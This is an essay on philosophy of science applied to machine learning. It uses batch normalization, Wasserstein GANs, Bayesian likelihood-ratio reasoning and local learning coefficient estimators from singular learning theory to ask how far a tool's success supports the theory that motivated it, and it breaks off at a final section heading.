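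The best-known example in machine learning is batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015 to make networks train faster. A network computes its activations in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and training processes the examples in small batches. For each activation, batch normalization takes the values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the values for three examples are 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation about 1.63, so the new values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then multiplies these by one number and adds another, both of which it learns in training.

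Ioffe and Szegedy wanted batch normalization to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. When training changes the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers also changes, and the later layers have to adapt. The theory contains at least four claims: the inputs shift, the shift slows training, batch normalization reduces the shift, and this reduction is why it speeds up training. People can use the method without believing any of them. Ioffe and Szegedy also listed other benefits, such as preventing the gradients (the signals used to update the network's parameters) from exploding or vanishing, so the method might speed up training even if the fourth claim were false.

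Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, deliberately reintroduced the shift in layer inputs. They trained three versions of a standard image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added to every activation immediately after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so the next layer never received stable inputs.

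The noisy version trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain network. Yet the noisy network's inputs were visibly less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all, which shows that the noise was not trivial.

This is strong evidence against the fourth claim, but the last comparison also gives the theory some support. The noise ruined the plain network, so a severe enough shift can do harm, and batch normalization prevented that harm. One possible reason is that the next normalization layer removes much of the disturbance. The experiment still shows that batch normalization can give nearly all its benefit while the inputs remain unstable, which the original explanation gave no reason to expect.

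Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second definition of shift, closer to the idea of a moving target, in case the first was wrong. For each layer, they calculated the gradient before and after updating the layers below it. If those updates change the layer's task, the two gradients should differ. They differed at least as much in networks with batch normalization as in networks without it. In a simplified 25-layer network, there was almost no shift without batch normalization, while with it the two gradients were almost unrelated. The normalized networks still trained better. By this measure, the third claim is also false.

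They also replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These variants made the inputs shift more than in the plain network, but improved training just as much. This was the deletion test carried out in code, since it removed the part of the method that was supposed to stabilize the inputs and checked what was lost.

### The fate of the two explanations

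Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. Each training step follows the gradient computed at its starting point, so a long step can increase the loss if the gradient changes abruptly along the way. A smoother loss keeps the gradient accurate over a longer distance, which lets training safely take larger steps. They measured how much the gradient changed along such a step and found that, early in training, it changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization. They also proved, under some conditions, that adding a batch normalization layer makes the loss smoother.

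The new explanation deserves the same scrutiny as the old one. The measurements show that smoothness and fast training occur together, and the other normalizations produced both. But the smoothness explanation has no counterpart to the noise experiment, which would require making the loss rough again while leaving batch normalization in place. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a rival account, in which the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately. *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond* (2024) reports that it remains doubtful whether smoothness is enough to explain the method's success. Researchers can show that a tool doesn't rely on a theory's central claim without knowing what makes the tool work.

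Some textbooks still teach the old explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the claim that later layers must keep adapting as their inputs change. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that smoothing is the better explanation, though it calls the two views complementary and says smoothing is easier to test directly. The error has probably lasted because students can use batch normalization well after reading any of these books.

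The error matters more to people who design new methods. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges the evidence that batch normalization's gains seem unrelated to reducing the shift, but still proposes a new way to measure and limit it. That aim is awkward because, as the paper also points out, the shift disappears completely when a network's gradients vanish, since its layers stop changing and the network stops learning.

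According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), modern networks increasingly use versions such as RMSNorm, which rescale the activations without first subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean was half of the remedy under the original theory, but *Bug or Feature$^2$* finds that it also had an unintended side effect. It limited the weights' tendency to drift towards negative values, and this drift is likely to return without it. A step can lose its original justification and still be useful for another reason, so a deletion test's result applies only to the kind of success the reviewer asked about.

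### Making the theory's condition hold

The opposite experiment is to make a tool better satisfy a condition that it currently meets badly. If the tool works because it meets that condition, its results should improve, but this did not happen with Wasserstein GANs.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial examples such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. The Wasserstein version is named after a measure of the distance between two collections. If each collection were a heap of earth, the distance would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. According to the motivating theory, the discriminator estimates this distance between the real and artificial examples, and the generator is trained to reduce it. To make the estimate valid,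 the designers had to limit how steeply the discriminator's output could change between similar pictures. The most popular version does this by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) first checked how well the discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 pictures, which was 41.21. They then trained the discriminator for 300,000 steps, although it normally gets about ten at most before the generator changes again. Its estimate was still about ten times too small.

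They next tried a method that estimates the distance between two batches of pictures very accurately. It generated blurred faces, while the popular version, which estimates the distance badly, generated realistic ones. The blur might have been caused by how the accurate method trains its discriminator, so they also removed the discriminator and calculated a close relative of the distance directly. The faces were still blurred. The problem seems to be the distance itself, which compares pictures pixel by pixel. Measured this way, a batch of copies of the average face is closer to a batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces is. A generator that succeeded in reducing the distance would therefore learn to produce averages.

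Stanczuk and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein GAN works because it limits the discriminator's steepness. On a small test problem, the same limit also improved an ordinary GAN, which the Wasserstein theory gives no reason to expect. They also cite a large comparison in which ordinary GANs with tuned settings did about as well as the Wasserstein version. The designers used the theory to arrive at a useful constraint, but their reason for choosing it now looks wrong.

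Something close to the original theory may still be true. Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, proved that one form of the penalty makes the ideal discriminator calculate a different measure of the work needed to move earth, in which moving it takes more work where there is more traffic. This measure is always larger than the Wasserstein distance unless the two collections are identical. The estimates that were too small don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns the best possible discriminator, while Stanczuk and colleagues measured discriminators that training produced, with a slightly different penalty and after rescaling. Milne and Nachman can only speculate about why calculating their measure should lead to good pictures.

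## Calculating how far a success supports the theory

A deletion test shows which of a theory's claims a tool's success could support. How strongly the success supports them depends on how likely it would have been if those claims were false. Wasserstein GANs made realistic pictures, but well-tuned ordinary GANs did about as well, so the pictures were weak evidence for any claim specific to the Wasserstein theory. Probability theory turns this judgment into a short calculation.

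### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Let T stand for the claims that the tool relies on, and E for the result, here that the tool works. There are two ways to calculate the probability that T and E are both true. One is to multiply the probability of T by the probability of E if T is true. The other is to multiply the probability of E by the probability of T once we know E. Both must give the same answer, so

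P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E).

The same formula holds for "not T". Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves

P(T given E) / P(not T given E) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(E given T) / P(E given not T)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, given the result. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same comparison before the result. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, state the rule in this form for any two competing hypotheses. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the theory, one below 1 counts against it, and one of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

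Suppose that before a tool is tried, a reviewer gives the theory behind it a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The tool has a 0.9 chance of working if the theory is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a success multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 0.27. If the tool instead had only a 0.1 chance of working when the theory is false, the ratio would be 9, and a success would raise the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 0.69.

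Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such theories are true, and that 180 of those produce a working tool. If 480 of the 800 false theories also produce one, then 180 of the 660 working tools come from true theories. If only 80 of the false theories produce one, the share is 180 of 260.

People often ignore the prior probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* illustrates the mistake with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a hundred has the disease, then among 1,000 people the test is positive for 10 who are ill and 99 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, not 90%. Some philosophers argue that inferring a theory's truth from its success is the same mistake, and that it is hard to correct because nobody knows what fraction of theories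 are true.

A grant panel has the same difficulty, because there is no list showing which alignment theories are true. Reviewers can partly avoid it by reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior. With a ratio of 1.5, a sceptic who gave the theory a probability of 0.05 moves to 0.07, and someone who started at 0.5 moves to 0.6. With a ratio of 9, they move to 0.32 and 0.9. They still disagree about the theory, but they can agree on how much the result should change each estimate.

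### How likely was success anyway?

A tool's developers can usually explain why their theory made success likely. Estimating the chance of success if the theory is false is much harder, because that possibility includes every alternative, even those nobody has thought of. Dorling (1982) handles this in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* by dividing belief among the rival theories, reserving some for unknown ones, and averaging how probable each would make the result.

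Suppose the tool in the invented example changes a model's behaviour by editing a part of the network that the theory picks out. One rival explanation is that almost any edit of that size would have done the same. The developers can test this with a baseline that edits a randomly chosen part and keeps everything else the same, including the size of the edit. The weights below show how a reviewer might divide belief among the alternatives, assuming the theory is false.

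| Explanation if the theory is false | Weight | Chance that the tool works | Chance that the tool works and the random edit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost any edit of that size would work | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| A different theory is right about which parts matter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Something nobody has thought of | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The 0.6 comes almost entirely from the first row, so the explanation in that row is the one worth testing. Suppose that, if the theory is true, there is a 0.8 chance that the tool will work and the random edit will fail. If we see that result, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.09, or about 9, and belief in the theory rises from 0.2 to 0.69. Without the random-edit baseline, it would have risen only to 0.27.

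The random edit might instead work as well as the tool. The chance that both work is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 if it is false. Belief in the theory then falls to about 0.05, so the trial as a whole is evidence against the theory even though the tool worked as its developers hoped.

The baseline should remove whatever is important according to the theory. For a sparse autoencoder, that could mean replacing the learned dictionary entries with random ones.

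The numbers in such a table are guesses, but reviewers can ask people who hold each rival view how likely they think the result is. They need to ask before anyone knows the answer, because almost everyone finds a result unsurprising afterwards. The maze project behind activation steering collected forecasts before publishing its results. The theory's supporters should give forecasts too, and for every possible outcome. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* imagines Grek, an early student of gravity, predicting what will happen when Thag, who believes that rocks do what they want to do, lets go of a rock. Thag can explain the rock's fall afterwards, but could have explained a rise equally well. If Thag spread belief evenly over up, down and anything else, Thag gave the fall a probability of a third. If Grek gave it 0.95, the fall raises the odds of Grek's theory against Thag's by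 a factor of nearly three.

Dorling also asks whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes in the guesses. If reviewers can't agree whether the tool's chance of success without the theory was 0.4 or 0.7, a success raises belief in the theory from 0.2 to between 0.24 and 0.36. Even 0.36 is too low to justify basing a safety plan on the theory, so the reviewers don't need to settle the disagreement.

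### One success out of how many?

The calculation so far assumes that the developers tried once and would have reported the result either way. Suppose each attempt to build a tool from a theory has a 0.4 chance of success if the theory is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. A single successful attempt has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises belief in the theory from 0.2 to 0.33.

Now suppose the team makes ten independent attempts and reports only that it has a working tool. The reviewer then knows only that at least one attempt succeeded. The chance of this is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994 if the theory is true and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.1, so the reviewer's belief in the theory rises only to 0.22, because the team would very probably have had a working tool in either case.

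If the team reports all ten attempts, the evidence can count against the theory. Each success multiplies the odds by 2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. One success and nine failures multiply the odds by 2 × 0.75⁹ = 0.15, which lowers belief in the theory from 0.2 to below 0.04. Three successes out of ten leave it almost unchanged, and four multiply the odds by nearly 3. A reviewer who doesn't know how many attempts there were can't tell whether a reported success is evidence for the theory or against it.

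The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a case that Kish discussed in 1959. Researchers compared a large number of infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some were likely to look impressive by chance. Twenty experiences and ten traits, for example, would make 200 pairs, and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about ten of them even if no experience affected any trait.

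Failed attempts can go unreported even when nobody is hiding them. If ten groups each try a theory once, and only the group that succeeds thinks its result is worth writing up, readers see one success and no failures. A funder who supports several of these groups may be the only person who knows about the other nine, and can ask each for a short note on what it tried.

Earlier failures hardly reduce the tool's instrumental value. If the tenth attempt produced a steering method that beats its baseline on new cases, users can benefit from it even though the first nine failed. The failures do matter when judging the theory, the cost of the research, and heuristic credit.

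### Predicting a result and fitting it afterwards

Many people trust a result more if researchers predicted it than if they adjusted their theory to fit it. Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers for *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. Among natural scientists, 54.7% said that new phenomena a theory correctly predicted were better evidence than known phenomena it explained, as did the same share of philosophers but only 36.4% of social scientists. The disagreement is old. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists should put much weight on them.

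The philosopher John Worrall holds that a result is use-novel, and can support a theory, if physicists did not need it to set one of the theory's adjustable numbers. He thinks it makes no difference whether the result was known before the theory, and *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) repeats this point. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. In Worrall's view, the fringes support a particular wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to think that light is a wave. If that wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, the single-slit pattern supports the wave theory itself.

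Steele and Werndl give a small numerical case where Worrall's rule works. Two theories give different formulas for how a quantity z depends on x and y. The first is ax + by + c and the second is dx + ey² + f, so each has three adjustable numbers. In three measurements, z is 6 when x = 1 and y = 2, 8 when x = 2 and y = 3, and 12 when x = 2 and y = 4. Both formulas can fit these perfectly, the first as −2x + 4y. If the two theories started out equally plausible, in all their versions, they still are. A fourth measurement, at x = 3 and y = 4, gives 10. The first formula predicted 10 and the second about 11.1, so this measurement decides in favour of the first theory.

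However, Steele and Werndl reject the rule as a general principle. Their counterexample is a climate study by Willett and colleagues, who compared two versions of a model with humidity records from 1973 to 2003. One version included human and natural influences on the climate, and the other included only natural ones. The records were used to set the strength of each influence, but no setting made the natural-only version fit well. The same records therefore served both to tune the model and to support the claim that human influences matter. The likelihood ratio explains the difference between the two cases. Both formulas were certain to fit the three points, but a model without human influences was much less likely to fit the humidity records, however it was tuned.

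In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that fitting a theory to data is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means matching the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we can see both theories, measure how well they fit and count their adjustable numbers, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions. If we can't, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie. Fitting is often harmless, as in Hitchcock and Sober's example of Marsha, which Douglas and Magnus (2013) repeat in *State of the field*. Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and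 151 centimetres wide. Nobody would trust her conclusion more if she had guessed the width beforehand.

Worrall disagrees with Hitchcock and Sober about why prediction seems to matter, but none of them thinks that predicting a result has special power of its own. For a tuned method, their arguments lead to the same question of how likely the tuning was to produce a success if the theory is false. Suppose an untuned tool would work with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. If trying fifty settings raises the lower probability to 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.5. The developers can measure the lower probability by repeating the whole fifty-setting search on a version of the problem without the condition the theory relies on.

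Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the planned analysis and the number of attempts before collecting the data. It helps because outsiders can rarely see how many settings a team tried or which results it dropped. But it can't make a test informative about the theory if the tool was bound to pass. A cook could preregister the prediction that a seared steak will turn brown, but the browning wouldn't show whether searing seals in the juices.

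Preregistration also relies on the data being new. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, adjusts her theory to the result, and then publicly predicts it. With an AI model that anyone can download, this might take an afternoon, so a test set held back by somebody else is better protection than a dated preregistration. Dellsén (2025), however, argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that fitting known data can have an advantage, because scientists are less likely to have manipulated those data to suit the theory. A team that has publicly predicted a result has a reason to find it. This advantage seems real but small, and most of the worry would go away if another group ran the test.

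### How much a failure counts against the theory

The same rule applies when a tool fails, using the chances of failure in place of the chances of success. In the invented example where the tool works with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false, the ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.9, and belief in the theory falls from 0.2 to below 0.03, which would be close to a refutation. But 0.9 is a very high probability to assign to a new method working, because many things besides the theory have to go right.

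The physicist Pierre Duhem stated that a physicist can never test "an isolated hypothesis", only a whole group of them (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). The group includes the hypothesis of interest and auxiliary assumptions, such as that the code has no bugs, the network is large enough and the training ran for long enough. When a prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

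Dorling shows how to use probabilities to assign blame when a prediction fails. Laplace calculated from Newton's theory how much the moon's motion should gradually speed up, and his answer matched the observations, which astronomers counted as a triumph. Adams later found an oversight in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched, but astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. Dorling argues that this unequal treatment was rational, even though it looks like favouritism.

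The calculation also relied on an auxiliary assumption, that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If the earth turns more slowly, the moon seems to speed up.) Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. If Newton was right, the mismatch could arise only if the auxiliary was false, which had a probability of 0.4. If Newton was wrong, the mismatch could also arise with the auxiliary true, because the correct theory might speed up the moon by itself. Dorling estimates that 1 in 50 rival theories would do this, which adds 0.6/50 to the 0.4 and makes 0.412. (The chance of matching the exact size of the effect cancels out.) The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.412, or 0.97. Belief in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while belief in the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

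The auxiliary loses far more probability than Newton's theory even when it starts out more probable. Dorling tries a case where the auxiliary starts at 0.99 and Newton's theory at 0.9, and they fall to about 0.17 and 0.75. Newton's theory kept most of its probability mainly because its rivals could not explain the moon's speeding-up either. If they had all predicted it, the ratio in the original case would have been 0.4, and belief in Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.78. Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences are usually in this weaker position. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, and when they rose, many rival theories could easily explain the rise.

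Suppose the theory is true but there is only a one in three chance that the developers have implemented the method properly. If a proper implementation works with probability 0.9 and a bad one never does, the chance of success is 0.3. If the theory is false, the chance of success is still 0.1. A success now has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of the theory from 0.2 to 0.43, but a failure has a ratio of 0.7/0.9 and lowers it only to 0.16. An early failure of a difficult method should therefore not worry the theory's supporters much.

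A team that put the chance of success at 0.9 in its grant proposal can't reduce it to 0.3 after the tool fails. Reviewers should therefore ask for the forecast in advance, along with the assumptions most likely to be wrong. Testing those assumptions separately also helps. If the developers first show that their method finds a structure they planted in a small network, the chance that the implementation is sound might rise from a third to 0.9. A failure on a real network would then lower belief in the theory from 0.2 to about 0.05.

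Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses the case to show that such additions can lead to discoveries as well as shield a theory from criticism. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the phlogiston theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Astronomers could look for the planet with a telescope, whereas negative weight conflicted with what people knew about matter. An explanation such as "the dictionary was too small" is more like the proposal of an unseen planet, provided that somebody then trains a larger dictionary and accepts the result.

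Repeated failures add up if they have different causes. Five independent failures, each with the ratio of 0.7/0.9, would lower belief in the theory from 0.2 to about 0.07. If all five used the same faulty code, they would lower it little more than a single failure would.

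## Learning-coefficient estimators and singular learning theory

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is harder to separate from its theory than activation steering is, because singular learning theory (SLT) defines the quantity being estimated. Nobody disputes the theorem behind the definition, but people disagree about whether it describes networks of the size that companies train, on the amount of data they use. The estimator could be useful whether or not the theorem describes those networks.

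### The free-energy formula

Imagine a learner that spreads its belief over every possible setting of a network's parameters and updates it by Bayes' rule. After n examples, its belief in a setting w is proportional to its starting belief times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. How much belief ends up in the region around a trained setting w₀ depends on how low the loss gets there, and also on how much of the region does nearly as well. Minus the logarithm of the region's total is its free energy F, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Watanabe proved that for large n

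F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n,

where λ is the learning coefficient. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is a charge for complexity. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B, but a coefficient lower by 50. The learner prefers A while 0.01n is less than 50 log n, which is true up to about 54,500 examples, and then switches to B. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition and look for similar ones in ordinary training.

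The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the set of good settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If the loss is w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε. The length of that interval is proportional to ε to the power 1/2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is proportional to ε to the power 1/4, so λ is 1/4. Halving ε leaves 71% of the interval in the first case and 84% in the second. With a lower coefficient, more of the set remains as ε shrinks, so it takes less information to pick out a good setting.

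In a textbook statistical model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are different because many parameter settings give the same function. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a²b². This is zero whenever a or b is zero, and λ is 1/2 instead of the usual 1 for two parameters. Points where the loss is flat in this way are called singularities.

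### What the estimator computes

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues take a random walk through the settings near w₀ instead. They average the loss along the walk, subtract the loss at w₀, and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w₀)).

The walk should visit each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

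If the nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one, the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low. Each step of the walk follows the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, adds a pull back towards w₀, and adds random noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

| Setting | What it controls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| β, the inverse temperature (with n, the number of examples) | How strongly the walk prefers low loss; the theory recommends β = 1/log n | The reading changes with β |
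| γ, the localisation strength | How hard the walk is pulled back to w₀ | Too weak and the walk leaves the region; too strong and the pull drowns out the loss |
| Step size | How far each step goes | Too small and the reading is too low; too large and it is too high, or the walk blows up |
| Number of steps | How well the walk explores | Too few and the reading is too low |

With one parameter and no pull, we can calculate the reading exactly. For the loss w², the settings the walk visits are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals that variance, so multiplying by nβ gives a reading of 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the reading is 1/4. Both readings match the theorem for any nβ.

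For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the second term is larger within 0.01 of zero, so the exact coefficient is 1/2. But at nβ = 10,000 the walk is typically about 0.06 from zero, where w⁴ is more than 30 times larger than the second term, so the second term barely affects the walk.

| nβ | Examples needed if β = 1/log n | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 117,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 million | about 2.1 billion | 0.37 |
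| 10 billion | about 260 billion | 0.49 |

The reading of 0.25 correctly describes how the set of settings with good loss shrinks when the tolerance is around 1/10,000. An engineer deciding how precisely to store the parameter at that tolerance would want 0.25, not 0.5. But 0.25 is not the quantity in the theorem, and a longer walk at the same nβ would not bring the reading any closer to it.

### What researchers have done with it

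The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network can do no more than a single matrix, but its parameters have many redundancies, and in 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues built 545 of these networks at random, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates followed the exact values over the whole range, and also did so when ordinary training had found w₀, as it does in practice.

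This result is impressive, and anyone can check it without believing that SLT describes language models. But the conditions were favourable. A network of the same kind generated the data, so a perfect solution existed and the singularities were exact.

Nobody knows the true LLC of the networks people use, so researchers compare estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones). The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to compare them, but the LLC estimates differed. Settings that gave lower estimates also gave higher accuracy on new images.

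Other work has followed LLC estimates through training. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery studied networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* recounts that the estimates tracked the length of a description of what the network had learned, and so distinguished memorised answers from a general method. This fits the finding that LLC estimates track the onset of generalisation in grokking. Researchers have also restricted the estimator's walk to one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), holding all other parameters fixed, to follow how the heads specialise.

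Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared the LLC with how far a language model can be compressed. They used the Pythia models, a public family of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies saved throughout training. For each copy, they rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of levels and found the fewest levels that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the LLC, which explained at least 98% of its variation in a fit that left out some copies.

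The 98% figure is less informative than it sounds, because both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves of a similar shape. Someone who knew only how long a model had trained could have predicted its compressibility fairly well. A harder test would compare models of the same size after the same number of steps. Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced matrices with products of smaller ones, the relation mostly held but flattened late in the training of the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the curves were too ragged to compare.

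Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the theory to choose training data. They estimated how each kind of example changes the measurements of a network's internal structure, then reversed the calculation to find which examples would produce a change they wanted. In one experiment they trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets of each type, and only the omitted sequences would show which rule it had learned.

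According to the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner choosing between two perfect solutions prefers the one with the lower coefficient. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by n. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the coefficient of one solution and leave the other alone. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
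|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, and further for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 networks learned to count, a large effect in the predicted direction, and the measured LLCs moved as intended. With the "almost equal" data, the networks also shifted as predicted, but the LLCs did not move as Wang and Murfet intended. They suggest this is because their method assumes tiny changes to the data, and these were not tiny.

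The formula also applies to Bayesian learning, whereas these networks learned by ordinary gradient descent. Wang and Murfet describe the link between the two as a hypothesis, and their results give it some support. A reviewer would still want to see what happens if someone picks the extra examples by common sense. A reviewer would want the same comparison for their other experiment, in which giving no weight to certain tokens almost entirely prevented a small language model from developing the heads that continue repeated text. Most of those tokens were part of repeated text, so many people would have guessed that giving them no weight would stop the model from learning to continue it.

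### Where the readings go wrong

Sampler settings that work for one network often don't work for another. As their linear networks grew, Lau and colleagues had to cut the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and take five times as many steps. They advise tuning the sampler separately for each model size. They could check their estimates for linear networks against Aoyagi's formula, but there is no such formula for language models, and you can't tell from the estimate alone whether the sampler was badly tuned.

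The problem is more serious for β. Urdshals and colleagues could not use the theory's recommended value on the Pythia models because it made the estimates unstable, so they set nβ to 30. This gave estimates in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, and they list these values as unrealistic. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 150 at nβ = 30 means the loss along the walk averaged 5 higher than the trained model's. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, so the walk was mostly visiting models that perform far worse than the trained one.

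Their theory of compression shows the same mismatch. It implies that the bits needed per parameter should rise with (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated loss. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so if the λ reading for the largest model rose by 500, each parameter should need an extra 500/6.9 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of a bit. Any visible change in the number of rounding levels is far larger. This does not refute the formula, which strictly holds only for small tolerances, but it means the straight lines support the ordering of the readings and not their size.

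Readings can also be negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. This happens when w₀ is not at a local minimum and the walk finds a lower loss than it started with. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out the simplest case, in which the loss has a constant slope g and the reading is −(nβ)²g²/γ. With nβ = 10,000, γ = 100 and a slope of only 0.01, that is −100. In networks learning to recognize handwritten digits, Cai found an average reading of −3,161 after the first pass through the data, and the average stayed negative until after the eighth. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter walk or a stronger pull, but each of these can keep the walk from exploring enough. In their own image experiments, they removed the negative readings by hand and report that there were too few to change the curves.

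The choice of baseline loss can even determine whether the estimates rise or fall. Between the 40th and 100th passes, Cai's estimates rose from 253 to 373 when compared with the starting loss, but fell from 117 to 91 when compared with the lowest loss along the walk. Someone looking for stages of development in these networks could therefore report either rising or falling complexity from the same walks.

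An older method avoids this choice by using the variance of the loss along the walk, multiplied by (nβ)². For the loss w² this also gives 1/2. But the walk estimates the loss from small batches, which add noise. Cai measured this noise by evaluating each setting several times, and it made up 77.5% of the variance at the 40th pass. The variance fell from then on with the noise included, but after Cai subtracted the noise, it rose in all five networks. Cai treats the corrected number as a measurement at a chosen scale and does not claim that it is the LLC.

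The walk is also not guaranteed to converge to the distribution in the formula. Known convergence theorems require conditions such as steadily shrinking steps, and some networks do not meet them. In addition, the theorem concerns a region with a sharp boundary. Lau and colleagues replaced that boundary with a soft pull, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that the coefficient stays the same.

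### Vaintrob's argument

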